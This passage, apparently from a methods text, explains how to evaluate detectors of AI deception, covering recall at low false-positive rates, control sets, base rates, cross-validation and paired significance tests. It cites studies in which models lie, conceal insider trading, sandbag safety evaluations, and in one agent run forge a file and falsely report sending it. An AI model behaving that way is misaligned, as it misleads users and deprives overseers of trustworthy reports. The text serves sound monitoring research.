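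Naming the threshold rule is not enough either, because a threshold that flags 1% of one set of honest replies may flag a much larger share of another. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which studies detectors for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), tests for this by comparing the intended FPR with the FPR measured on a separate set of harmless prompts. The difference can be large for deception probes too. The benchmark's Follow-Up Probe has a balanced accuracy of 0.26 on HP-KR, so its recall + 1 − FPR is 0.52, and its FPR exceeds its recall by 0.48. It therefore flagged at least 48% of the honest replies, at a threshold meant to flag 1%.

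Readers can rarely work out recall and false positive rate (FPR) from a published balanced accuracy. A value of 0.75 could mean that a detector catches half the lies with no false alarms, or that it catches every lie but also flags half the honest replies. Reporting recall and FPR separately removes the ambiguity and lets readers decide how much each kind of error matters and apply their own estimate of how common lies are.

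A report should also give the FPR for each kind of honest reply, with the number of replies in each. For example, the knowledge-denial contrast on HP-KR has an FPR of 95% on 135 honest denials and 0% on 1,865 claims of knowledge. The overall FPR of 6.4% does not show this difference.

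## How to read recall at a low false-positive rate

Someone who can review only a limited number of flags has reason to fix the false-positive rate first and then ask how many lies the detector catches. This gives measures such as recall at 1% FPR, which researchers compute as follows:

1. Score a control set, meaning replies that they assume to be honest.
2. Put the threshold at the 99th percentile of these scores, so that 1% of the control replies score higher.
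3. Score the lies and count the share that exceed the threshold.

With 2,000 control replies, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate (FPR) is the 21st highest control score, because 20 replies, or 1%, exceed it. If 70 of 139 lies also exceed it, recall at 1% FPR is 70/139, or 0.50. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) describes this measure as popular with practitioners such as antivirus vendors.

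The procedure only works if the highest scores differ from one another. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, aimed to block 1% of honest sessions but blocked 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5% in three replications. Many honest sessions shared the highest score, so a cutoff that kept the rate strictly below 1% would have blocked nothing. A language model that judges transcripts can have the same problem. Cooney and colleagues had their judge rate, from 0 to 10, its confidence that a reply was a lie. If such a judge gives 3% of honest replies a 10, it has no usable threshold at 1% FPR.

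### Base rates and the share of correct flags

Most replies from a deployed model are presumably honest, so even a low FPR can produce more false alarms than there are lies. The share of flags that are correct is called precision. If π is the share of replies that are deceptive, then

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 is deceptive, and a detector has 95% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Out of 100,000 replies, it flags 95 of the 100 deceptive replies and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 flags are correct, a precision of about 9%. If 1 reply in 100 is deceptive, it flags 950 deceptive replies and 990 honest ones, and its precision is 49%.

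| Deceptive replies | Precision at 1% FPR | Precision at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 9% |

The same formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that a flagged reply is deceptive are the odds before the flag, π / (1 − π), multiplied by recall / FPR. Halving recall halves the odds, while cutting the FPR to a tenth multiplies them by ten. A detector with 50% recall at 0.1% FPR would catch 50 of the 100 lies in the example and raise about 150 flags, so about a third of its flags would be correct. Its flags would take far less time to review than those of the detector with 95% recall at 1% FPR, but its balanced accuracy would be only 0.75, compared with 0.97.

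*Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) notes that medical screening tests need a very low FPR, whereas a diagnostic test for a fatal disease may have a somewhat higher one if it also catches very many cases. Monitoring every reply of a deployed model is like screening. An auditor who already thinks a particular answer is as likely to be a lie as not can tolerate a much higher FPR. With 95% recall, a 10% FPR would still give a precision of about 90%.

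### Why AUROC does not determine recall at a low FPR

AUROC gives equal weight to every FPR from 0 to 1, so the region below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to it. A simple model shows how low recall can be in that region when AUROC is high. Suppose the scores of honest replies are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of lies have mean *d* and the same standard deviation. The difference between a random lie's score and a random honest reply's score then has mean *d* and standard deviation √2, so

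AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2)

The 99th percentile of the honest scores is 2.326, so

recall at 1% FPR = Φ(*d* − 2.326)

An AUROC of 0.92 requires *d* = √2 × 1.405 = 1.987. Recall is then Φ(−0.339), or about 37%. The table gives recall under this model for other values.

| AUROC | Recall at 5% FPR | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 32% | 13% | 3% |
| 0.92 | 63% | 37% | 13% |
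| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.979 | 89% | 71% | 42% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |

Real scores may not follow this model. At an AUROC of 0.92, recall at 1% FPR would be 66% if the lies' scores had twice the standard deviation of the honest ones, but only 7% if they had half. Without assumptions about the distributions, the same AUROC allows any recall from 0 to 93% at 1% FPR. Recall could stay at zero until the FPR reaches 1% and then rise steeply, or it could jump to 93% at that point and stay there.

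A compromise is to average recall over all FPRs below some limit α, by computing the area under the ROC curve up to α and dividing it by α. This average depends less on one exact cutoff than recall at a single FPR does, but it still doesn't give the user a threshold.

### AgentDecept

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report a probe whose recall falls far below what the normal model predicts. They gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email and shopping, with pressures such as an official-looking notice or a corrupted file. An automated judge then compared the agents' reports with the record of what they had seen and done. In one run, an agent could not forward an unreadable return label, so it wrote its own label file under the original filename and told the user it had sent the printable label.

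The probe is supervised and targets falsification, meaning explicit claims that the record contradicts. Zhang and colleagues took its training labels from the judge and added synthetic dialogues for the rarer kinds of deception. They replay the transcript through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and the probe reads that model's activations rather than those of the agent that wrote the report. The highest token score becomes the score for the whole run, or trajectory. They tested the probe on 37 trajectories by Gemini models that contained falsification and 295 that did not.

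| Threshold | Trajectories caught | Recall | Recall in the normal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% FPR | 7 of 37 | 18.9% | 71% |
| 2% FPR | 21 of 37 | 56.8% | 79% |
| 5% FPR | 37 of 37 | 100% | 89% |

The probe has an AUROC of 0.979, but at 1% FPR it misses about four in five positive trajectories. A combined detector that also covers concealment and evasive wording has an AUROC of 0.943 and catches 17.9% of positives at 1% FPR and 35.9% at 2%.

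These figures are imprecise because there are only 37 positive trajectories. Catching 7 of 37 is compatible with a true recall between about 9% and 34%. Even the upper end is well below 71%, so the small sample alone does not explain the gap. Recall triples between the 1% and 2% thresholds, which suggests that many falsifying trajectories score just below a small group of high-scoring honest turns.

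### Rates per token, per turn and per conversation

The percentages in AgentDecept mix two units. Recall is the share of trajectories caught, while the FPR is the share of neutral turns flagged. A trajectory has 16 turns on average, and one flagged turn is enough to flag all of it. If false alarms occurred independently on each turn at a rate *f*, the share of honest trajectories of *T* turns with at least one false alarm would be

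1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

For 16 turns and a per-turn false-positive rate of *f* = 1%, about 15% of honest trajectories would have at least one false alarm if the false alarms were independent across turns. If they all fell in the same few trajectories, the share could be as low as 1%.

The reported AUROC limits the share of honest trajectories, *F*, that the 1% threshold can flag, provided that it compares trajectory scores, as the counts of 37 and 295 suggest. Recall is at most 0.189 at every trajectory-level FPR up to *F*, so the area above the ROC curve is at least 0.811 × *F*. That area is 1 − 0.979 = 0.021, so *F* is at most 2.6%, or 7 of the 295 honest trajectories. Therefore, either the false alarms are concentrated in a few trajectories, or the neutral turns used to set the threshold score higher than the turns in the honest trajectories. The AUROC doesn't limit this share for the 5% threshold,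 where recall is 100%. If false alarms occurred independently at that rate, they would affect 56% of the honest trajectories.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports results with false-positive rates measured both per call and per episode. It probes agents that another party tries to recruit into leaking information. With a threshold that flagged about 5% of individual model calls in control episodes, its probe of the model's reasoning caught most of the leaking calls in the development data. With a threshold that flagged about 5% of whole control episodes, it caught only about a third of the leaking episodes before the first leak. Warning before the first leak is also a harder task, so the stricter threshold doesn't account for the whole difference.

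Setting the threshold from token scores instead of reply scores can change a published result. The Apollo probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of those averages across control replies. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code instead took the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all control replies. Correcting this lowered the probe's recall on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

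Recall fell after the correction, possibly because pooling tokens gives long replies more weight. Single tokens vary more than averages, which would normally make the pooled threshold higher and cause recall to rise after the correction. But suppose 95 control replies have 200 low-scoring tokens each, and five have 10 high-scoring tokens each. The five short replies contribute only 50 of 19,050 tokens, or 0.3%, so the 99th percentile falls among the low scores. A threshold there would flag all five short replies, which is 5% of the control set instead of the intended 1%.

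To calculate precision, recall, FPR and the base rate must all use the same unit, such as turns or conversations. If false alarms are independent across turns, a detector would need an FPR of about 0.06% per turn to flag at most 1% of honest 16-turn conversations.

### The control set decides what the rate means

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) introduced the Apollo probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They tried two training sets, one contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other containing replies to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including ones where Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies unrelated to deception,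 the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies.

The 1% false-positive rate in this result was measured on unrelated chat, so it doesn't show how often the probe would flag a trading agent that honestly reports what it did. In the normal model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.96 catches only about 56% of lies when its threshold flags 1% of the honest replies in the same setting. Both figures could be true of one probe if honest replies in a setting that invites deception score higher than ordinary chat. Al Zami and colleagues cite this work as an example of a probe responding to deception-related scenarios. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider their probes promising but not good enough for a robust defence.

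Al Zami and colleagues tested the effect of changing the control set by comparing the Alpaca threshold with thresholds set separately on each dataset's own honest replies. The next table shows the results averaged over five Liars' Bench datasets, using activations from layer 40 of Llama. The base probe is supervised and trained on instructed pairs, without target labels. The other three detectors are zero-label.

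| Detector | Lies caught, 1% of own honest replies flagged | Lies caught, 5% flagged | Lies caught, 10% flagged | Lies caught at the Alpaca threshold | Honest replies flagged at the Alpaca threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended persona contrast | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Selected detector (extended contrast plus knowledge direction) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Base probe | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
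| Knowledge direction | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

The ranking of the detectors depends on the control set. At the Alpaca threshold, the selected detector catches the most lies, and the knowledge direction catches more than the base probe. But the knowledge direction flags 23% of the honest replies in the benchmark, at a threshold meant to flag 1%. When each detector is limited to flagging 1% of a dataset's own honest replies, the extended contrast catches the most lies and the knowledge direction the fewest. The selected detector's recall is then well below the extended contrast's, although their mean AUROCs are nearly equal.

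The extended contrast and the base probe both catch more lies when each dataset has its own threshold than when all datasets share one, even though they flag fewer honest replies on average. A single threshold can be too high for one dataset and too low for another. For example, the Alpaca threshold is too high for the base probe to catch any of the lies in HP-KR.

These rates imply low precision where lies are rare. If 1 reply in 1,000 were a lie, about 4% of the extended contrast's flags would be correct at its own 1% cutoffs, and just over 1% at the Alpaca threshold. At the Alpaca threshold, 0.15% of the knowledge direction's flags would be correct, barely above the base rate of 0.1%.

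The results on the benchmark's other three models are even weaker. The table shows the share of lies caught when the cutoff is set to flag 1% of each dataset's own honest replies.

| Model | Base probe | Extended persona contrast | Knowledge direction | Selected detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Gemma | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Mistral | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
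| Qwen | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

A detector with no information would catch 1% of the lies at a 1% false-positive rate, so none of these detectors is very useful on Qwen. A zero-label detector has the highest recall on each of the four models, but the best one varies by model, and none catches half of the lies on any model.

A control set can also fail to represent new honest traffic, even if it is similar. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested guardrails for AI agents based on text similarity. Its threshold flagged none of 192 control replies for either of two models. On 192 new control replies with different request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 for one model (7.8%) and 69 for the other (35.9%). The stricter threshold reduced the real problems caught for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1. These guardrails don't read activations, so the size of the shift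 may differ for probes, but probe scores can also depend on templates and formats.

### Sampling error in the false-positive rate

Even with a suitable control set, a low FPR is hard to measure because the estimate depends on very few flagged replies. Suppose a fixed threshold flags 5 of 500 new control replies. The estimated FPR is 1%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. If recall is 95% and 1 reply in 1,000 is a lie, precision could be anywhere from about 4% to 23% over that range.

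Finding no false alarms doesn't establish that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of no false alarms in *n* independent replies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence makes this probability 0.05:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

By the rule of three, zero false alarms in 300 replies show only that the true false-positive rate is probably below 1%. *Agentic Commerce Bench* applies the rule to a result of 0 in 80 and reports an upper bound of 3.8%.

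To claim with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 0.1%, researchers need *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or 2,995 control replies without a false alarm. If one false alarm occurs, they need about 4,740. Even a detector with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the target, has only a 22% chance of passing the 2,995-reply test. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within half its value, at the same confidence level, takes about 15 false alarms and so around 15,000 control replies.

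Choosing the threshold from a control set brings the same kind of error. When 20 of 2,000 Alpaca answers exceed a threshold, its true FPR on such answers is probably between 0.65% and 1.5%. When only two exceed it, the range is 0.03% to 0.36%, so the benchmark's control set is too small to support claims about a 0.1% FPR. Thresholds set on each dataset's own honest replies can be even less precise. The convincing-game dataset has only 100 honest replies for Llama, so only one reply exceeds a 1% threshold, and the true FPR could be from 0.2% to 5.4%.

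*Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) observed this variation in a detector for watermarked output. It divided 1,000 examples at random into groups of 200 and 800, set a threshold for a 5% FPR on one group and measured the rate on the other. Over 20 splits, the measured rate ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. Sampling error alone would give a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, since √(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/200 + 1/800)) = 0.017.

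All these calculations assume that replies are independent, but turns from one conversation, or replies to prompts written from one template, tend to have similar scores. Three thousand replies built from 30 templates may therefore give little more information about a new template than a much smaller control set would.

### Whether a control set is a form of label

A control set of everyday replies resembles labelled data because somebody has to assume that the replies are honest. But this assumption covers the whole set, so nobody has to judge individual replies. The set also contains no known lies, so it can't be used to determine which end of a direction means "lie". A detector that uses the control set only to choose its threshold can reasonably count as zero-label, as long as the assumption is disclosed.

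If some control replies are lies, the detector misses more lies. Suppose 40 of 2,000 control replies are lies, and a perfect detector scores every lie above every honest reply. A threshold that 20 control replies (1%) exceed would fall in the middle of the lies' scores. The detector would raise no false alarms, but its recall would be only about 50%. A weak detector would lose less recall, because it would not score the lies among the control replies highest.

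Setting a cutoff on a benchmark dataset's own honest replies requires labels from that dataset. The zero-label detectors' recalls of 0.47, 0.38 and 0.21 on Llama therefore measure how well their scores separate lies from honest replies, but a user without labels could not count on reaching those recalls.

Pressure-free versions of the same tasks could provide more relevant controls without labels, and AgentDecept has one for each task. But a model may also mislead without pressure. Zhang and colleagues scheduled a notice for the 15th turn of 24 tasks. The judge found deception in six of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs, and in four of those the notice had never arrived. The researchers had selected these tasks because the model had deceived on them before, so the rate is not typical, but it would have been wrong to assume that all pressure-free runs were honest.

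A monitor could avoid the assumption by flagging the highest-scoring 1% of all its traffic. If 100 of 100,000 replies are lies and the detector catches 95 of them, the other 905 flags fall on honest replies, so the FPR is 0.91%. This is close to the intended 1% because lies are rare. The rule would fail on a benchmark where lies are common. In the instructed-deception dataset, 3,045 of Llama's 5,432 replies are lies, so flagging the top 1% (54 replies) would catch at most 1.8% of the lies.

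## How cross-validation is used to compare detectors

A supervised probe's score is informative only on replies whose labels weren't used to train it, because a linear probe with many entries and few training replies can fit almost any labels perfectly. Researchers could set aside a fixed test set, but this leaves fewer of the scarce labels for training. A fifth of Llama's 267 convincing-game replies would be about 33 lies and 20 honest replies, and an AUROC of 0.80 measured on so few replies has a standard error of about 0.06.

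In *k*-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the replies into *k* parts called folds, train a probe on all but one fold, and test it on the remaining one. They repeat this with a new probe until each fold has been the test set once. With five folds, each probe would train on about 214 of the 267 replies and score the other 53. Every reply then has one score, from a probe that did not train on it.

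If a zero-label direction's formula, sign, layer and tokens are fixed in advance, the direction is the same in every fold and can be used to score all 267 replies at once. Researchers should still compare it with a supervised probe on the same held-out replies. If they tested the probe on one fold of 53 replies and the zero-label direction on all 267, a gap of 0.05 could easily arise because the lies in that fold were easier to detect.

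### Choosing the settings inside the training folds

Ordinary cross-validation protects only what the researchers refit in each fold. If they try 16 layers and report the one with the best cross-validated AUROC, the test labels have chosen the layer. Nested cross-validation avoids this by making such choices within the training folds:

1. Divide the data into outer folds.
2. Set one outer fold aside and divide the remaining data into inner folds.
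3. For each combination of layer and regularisation (the strength of the penalty on large weights), train on all but one inner fold and score the inner fold left out. Do this for every inner fold and keep the combination with the highest average AUROC.
4. Choose the threshold from the inner held-out scores, or from a separate control set. The scores of replies that the probe trained on are unsuitable because they separate lies from honest replies too well.
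5. Retrain the probe on all the training data with the chosen settings. Check the threshold rule against this final probe, since retraining can shift its scores.
6. Score the outer fold with the frozen probe and with the zero-label detector, and record both results and their difference.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every outer fold, then average the results.

Nested cross-validation with five outer folds, five inner folds, 16 layers and four penalties takes 5 × 5 × 16 × 4 = 1,600 training runs, plus five to retrain the chosen probes. This is practical for linear probes because the activations need to be computed only once. The chosen layer may differ between outer folds, so the average score across those folds measures how well the whole procedure works, including how it chooses a layer.

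The inner folds should hold out the same kind of unit as the outer ones. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on single datasets and found an average AUROC of 0.983 on held-out replies from the same dataset. When nearly every setting scores that well on replies from the training dataset, random inner folds don't reliably show which setting will work on a new one. Inner folds that leave out whole datasets directly measure how well each setting transfers.

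Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) used nested cross-validation in *Confidently Deceptive* to choose the layer and regularisation for probes on Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. They showed each model one of its own earlier answers, asked whether it was deceptive, and recorded the activations just before the model gave its verdict. GPT-5-Nano supplied the training labels by judging each answer along with the reasoning behind it. Because the data included answers to the same scenario under several system prompts, they kept all answers to a scenario in the same fold.

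When the prompt left out the model's reasoning, the probes had AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.96. To check whether selection had produced this result, Asad and colleagues shuffled the labels and repeated the selection. The 95th percentile of the resulting AUROCs was about 0.54, so selection is an unlikely explanation. However, shuffling individual labels generally can't detect leakage between similar replies, because those replies no longer tend to share a label after shuffling.

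The probes detected deception when the model was looking for it. But on activations recorded while the model was writing its answers, they picked the deceptive answer from two answers to the same scenario 66% to 69% of the time. Some random directions did better, with a 95th percentile of 73% for Qwen and 82% for GPT-OSS. Even a careful cross-validation therefore supports claims only about the kind of activations it used.

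Zero-label methods also need held-out data when researchers choose among variants by score. Five persona contrasts at 16 layers make 80 candidates, and the highest score among them will overstate how well that candidate detects deception. For a fair test, researchers would choose the candidate with the highest AUROC on the training folds and score it on the held-out fold. The method would no longer be strictly zero-label, since they would be using labels to choose the candidate, but the held-out score would be a fair estimate of how well a candidate chosen this way performs.

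A separate confirmation run can serve the same purpose as cross-validation. Al Zami and colleagues compared four sets of 30 to 150 role-play questions for building their selected detector. The four versions scored within 0.003 of each other on the development datasets, so the researchers used the largest set, following a tie rule fixed in advance. The extra questions showed no consistent benefit in a single confirmation run on other data, where the 150-question version scored 0.006 higher than the 30-question version on one set of lies and 0.024 lower on another.

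### What the split holds out

What a cross-validated score means depends on which replies the researchers keep together:

| Unit kept in one fold | What the score estimates |
|---|---|
| Single reply | Performance on further replies to the same prompts |
| Scenario, with all its replies | Performance in new situations of a familiar type |
| Dataset | Performance on data that other researchers may have collected in another way |
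| Kind of lie | Performance on lies with a new motive or form |

Splitting by single replies lets information leak from the training folds to the test fold. Suppose half the scenarios in a dataset produce lies 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A probe could ignore lying altogether, recognise the scenario, and output the share of lies it saw there during training. A random lie comes from a high-lying scenario with probability 0.8, and a random honest reply comes from a low-lying one with probability 0.8. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

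0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80

A random split can put replies from the same scenario in both the training and test sets. A supervised probe can then score above chance just by learning how often the model lies in each scenario. If the researchers hold out whole scenarios instead, a probe that learned only these rates should fall to chance. A zero-label direction doesn't use the training replies, so it gains nothing from the overlap. A random split can therefore make a supervised probe look better than a zero-label one when it is not.

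Leakage can also lower a score. Instructed datasets often contain the same statement twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with one to deceive. With ten random folds, about 90% of test replies have their paired reply in the training data, with the opposite label. A probe that has partly memorised the statement will then tend to predict the wrong label. Keeping both replies in the same fold prevents this too.

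*Caught and Corrected*, a post by CapSen AI founder Glover about his company's paper, describes testing a supervised probe on whole scenarios it had not been trained on. Glover wrote 48 scenarios in which a model discovers an inconvenient fact and is then asked about it. Some involve a salesperson with a defective product, and others involve an agent auditing its own failure or reporting a finding that could get it shut down. No prompt tells the model to lie. Gemini 3.5 Flash used the facts of each scenario to grade about 6,900 replies as deceptive or honest.

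The probe is a difference of means at one middle layer, with activations averaged over the answer's tokens. Glover trained it on 47 scenarios, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 48. He also calculated a within-scenario AUROC, which compares each deceptive reply only with honest replies from the same scenario, so a probe cannot raise this score by recognising situations in which the model often lies.

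| Model | Within-scenario AUROC | After removing the effect of reply length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.92 | 0.88 |

A probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model replied, scored between 0.45 and 0.59, and one that used only the length of the reply scored between 0.58 and 0.68. So neither the prompt nor the reply's length explains most of the result. Logistic regression and small neural networks did no better than the difference of means on the same activations.

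The machine grades serve as target labels, so the probe is supervised, although Glover calls the method annotation-free because no human labelled the replies. The probe may also have learned features of the text that the grader relied on. Its direction was almost identical to one built only from grades for concealment, with cosine similarities of at least 0.98, and it tended to miss flat falsehoods that concealed little. Leaving out one scenario still leaves others from the same family in the training data, so the scores do not measure how well the probe would work on a new family.

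Holding out a whole dataset is usually a harder test, but it can be easy if the labels closely match some other feature, such as the type of prompt. Asad and colleagues also tested their probes on ThoughtCrime, a dataset not used in training, and found AUROCs of 0.99 or more. But nearly all the deceptive answers in that dataset came from prompts that asked for falsehoods, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising the prompt. The researchers recommend quoting the lower, nested results instead. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.72 for five probes on deception data from outside their training distribution. At a 1% false-positive rate, those probes caught 2% to 8% of the deceptive examples.

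Hopkins and colleagues trained detectors on half the kinds of lie and tested them on the other half. The detectors were Gemma 3 models fine-tuned to answer the question "Did you lie?" about a transcript, rather than activation probes. Each fold had about 5,000 training examples, with equal numbers of lies and truths. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training, but levelled off at about 0.70 to 0.75 on the held-out kinds, barely above what the model achieved from a prompt alone.

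Most of the improvement came within the first 400 training examples, and neither more training nor a wider mixture of lies closed the gap. Hopkins and colleagues also trained detectors on one kind of lie at a time. A detector trained on models that falsely denied being able to make text drawings worked well on models that deliberately played bad chess, since in both cases the model pretends to be unable to do something. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Surface similarity between kinds of lies predicted transfer better than the researchers' own categories did.

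A result for "unseen kinds of lie" therefore depends on how researchers define the categories. Putting the text drawings in one fold and chess in another would produce a higher score than putting both in the same fold. Labelling mistakes that a detector learned in one setting may also account for part of the gap. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned their detectors with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of weights added to the model, so linear probes may show a gap of a different size.

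### Training on one dataset and testing on the others

To study transfer, researchers train a probe on each dataset and test each probe on all of them. The results form a matrix with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. The diagonal contains the results on held-out data from the same dataset, and the average of the other cells is often called the probe's transfer.

Al Zami and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on Llama's layer 40 activations for each of six datasets, five from Liars' Bench and one of instructed pairs, and tested each probe on all six. The probes averaged 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on the others, and six of the 30 cross-dataset scores were below chance. When the researchers instead trained each probe on five datasets together and tested it on the sixth, the average was 0.850. Both designs test on an unseen dataset,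 but training on several makes a probe less likely to rely on features that work in only one of them.

The matrix average can mislead for a zero-label direction. Al Zami and colleagues evaluate such directions with the same matrix by fitting a probe to their scores, so the training set determines only the sign and scale. If a direction scores below 0.5 on one dataset, training on that dataset reverses its sign for all the others.

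Their sycophancy contrast, which subtracts the average of five blunt or critical roles from that of five flattering ones, shows how much this matters. Its AUROC is 0.167 on HP-KR, the set of false denials of knowledge, and averages 0.936 on the other five sets. The 30 cells are then as follows:

| Training set | Test set | Cells | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the other five | Another of those five | 20 | 0.936 |
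| One of the other five | HP-KR | 5 | 0.167 |
| HP-KR | One of the other five | 5 | 0.064 |

The average over all 30 cells is (20 × 0.936 + 5 × 0.167 + 5 × 0.064) / 30 = 0.66. If the sign had been fixed in advance, the last row would have been 0.936 instead of 0.064, and the average would have been 0.81. A single inverted dataset therefore lowers the average both when it is the test set and when it is the training set.

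The lower figure is correct for someone who orients the direction on HP-KR. For a user who has no labels and keeps the sign as built, the relevant result is the direction's own AUROC on each dataset. Reversals can also exaggerate the difference between two zero-label directions if only one of them drops below 0.5 on a dataset, as happened with two persona contrasts on Mistral. Publishing the whole matrix lets readers see such cases.

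The 30 cells are not independent, because each dataset is the training set in five of them and the test set in another five. One unusual dataset therefore affects a third of the matrix.

### Whether a difference is real

Two of the five probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* have AUROCs of 0.722 (95% interval 0.69–0.76) and 0.696 (0.66–0.73) on the unfamiliar data. We cannot tell from the overlap between these intervals whether one probe is better, because both probes scored the same examples, and an unusually hard sample would have lowered both results.

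A paired comparison uses this by computing the difference on each sample. The variance of a difference between scores *A* and *B* is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

Suppose two detectors' AUROCs differ by 0.03 and each has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 0.028, so a difference of 0.03 would be unremarkable. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is only 0.013, and the difference is 2.4 standard errors from zero.

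The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the difference between two detectors' AUROCs. Researchers draw a new test set from the original with replacement, compute both AUROCs on it, and record the difference. After, say, 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences form an interval. Al Zami and colleagues used the same 1,000 resamples for every detector and counted a difference only when its interval excluded zero.

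Their resamples draw individual replies, which understates the uncertainty when many replies come from one scenario. Glover instead resampled whole scenarios to compute his intervals. To compare two detectors this way, one would draw 48 scenarios with replacement and score both detectors on all the replies in them. A scenario drawn twice counts twice for both detectors.

For an average over scenarios with *m* replies each, correlation ρ between replies in the same scenario multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 48 scenarios, 30 replies in each and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 6.8. The 1,440 replies then carry about as much information as 212 independent ones, and the confidence interval should be 2.6 times as wide as it would be if all the replies were independent. AUROC is not a simple average, so this is only a rough guide, but ignoring the correlation still makes its interval too narrow.

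Resampling a test set also keeps the trained probe fixed, although a new training sample might produce a different supervised probe. Al Zami and colleagues point out that their intervals do not cover the choice of datasets, roles or role-play replies. A sixth dataset might change the ranking. Researchers can include variation from the training sample by retraining on resampled data, but they must divide the data into folds before resampling. Otherwise, copies of the same reply can end up in both the training and test folds.

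Cross-validation does retrain the probe, which makes it tempting to treat the folds as repeated experiments. Suppose a supervised probe beats a zero-label detector by an average of 0.03 over ten folds, and the ten differences have a standard deviation of 0.04. An ordinary paired *t*-test gives

*t* = 0.03 / (0.04 × √(1/10)) = 2.4

The difference passes the test's 5% cutoff, which is 2.26 with nine degrees of freedom, but the test assumes that the ten differences are independent. They are not, because any two training sets in ten-fold cross-validation share eight ninths of their replies. If a few odd replies happen to improve the probe, its scores rise on most folds, and the spread between folds does not reflect this shared gain.

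Let the differences have variance σ² and let any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average over *k* folds is σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*, while the variance one observes between folds is, on average, only σ²(1 − ρ). Dividing one by the other gives the factor by which to multiply the observed variance:

1/*k* + ρ / (1 − ρ)

Nadeau and Bengio (2003) proposed approximating ρ by the share of the data in the test set. For ten folds this is 1/10, so the factor becomes 1/10 + 1/9 instead of 1/10. The corrected result is

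*t* = 0.03 / (0.04 × √(1/10 + 1/9)) = 1.6

The corrected *t* is below the cutoff, with a *p*-value of about 0.14 instead of 0.04. The correction also prevents researchers from making a result significant just by repeating the procedure. If they repeated the ten-fold procedure 100 times with new random splits and got the same average and standard deviation, the ordinary *t* would rise to 24 even though they had collected no new replies, while the corrected *t* could not exceed 2.25 however many times they repeated it.

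The value of ρ is an approximation that Nadeau and Bengio derived for repeated random splits, not for *k*-fold cross-validation. No exact replacement is available, because no estimator based on a single *k*-fold run is unbiased for the variance under every distribution of the data (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004). The corrected test is therefore a safeguard against obvious overconfidence, and a difference near its cutoff should be checked on new data.

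Overlapping training data doesn't affect a comparison between two fixed zero-label directions, since neither has a training set. If the scenarios are independent, resampling them is enough to estimate the uncertainty in the difference between the two detectors' scores. When one detector is supervised, its scores still depend on overlapping training data, so the differences between folds do too.

### Combining scores from different folds

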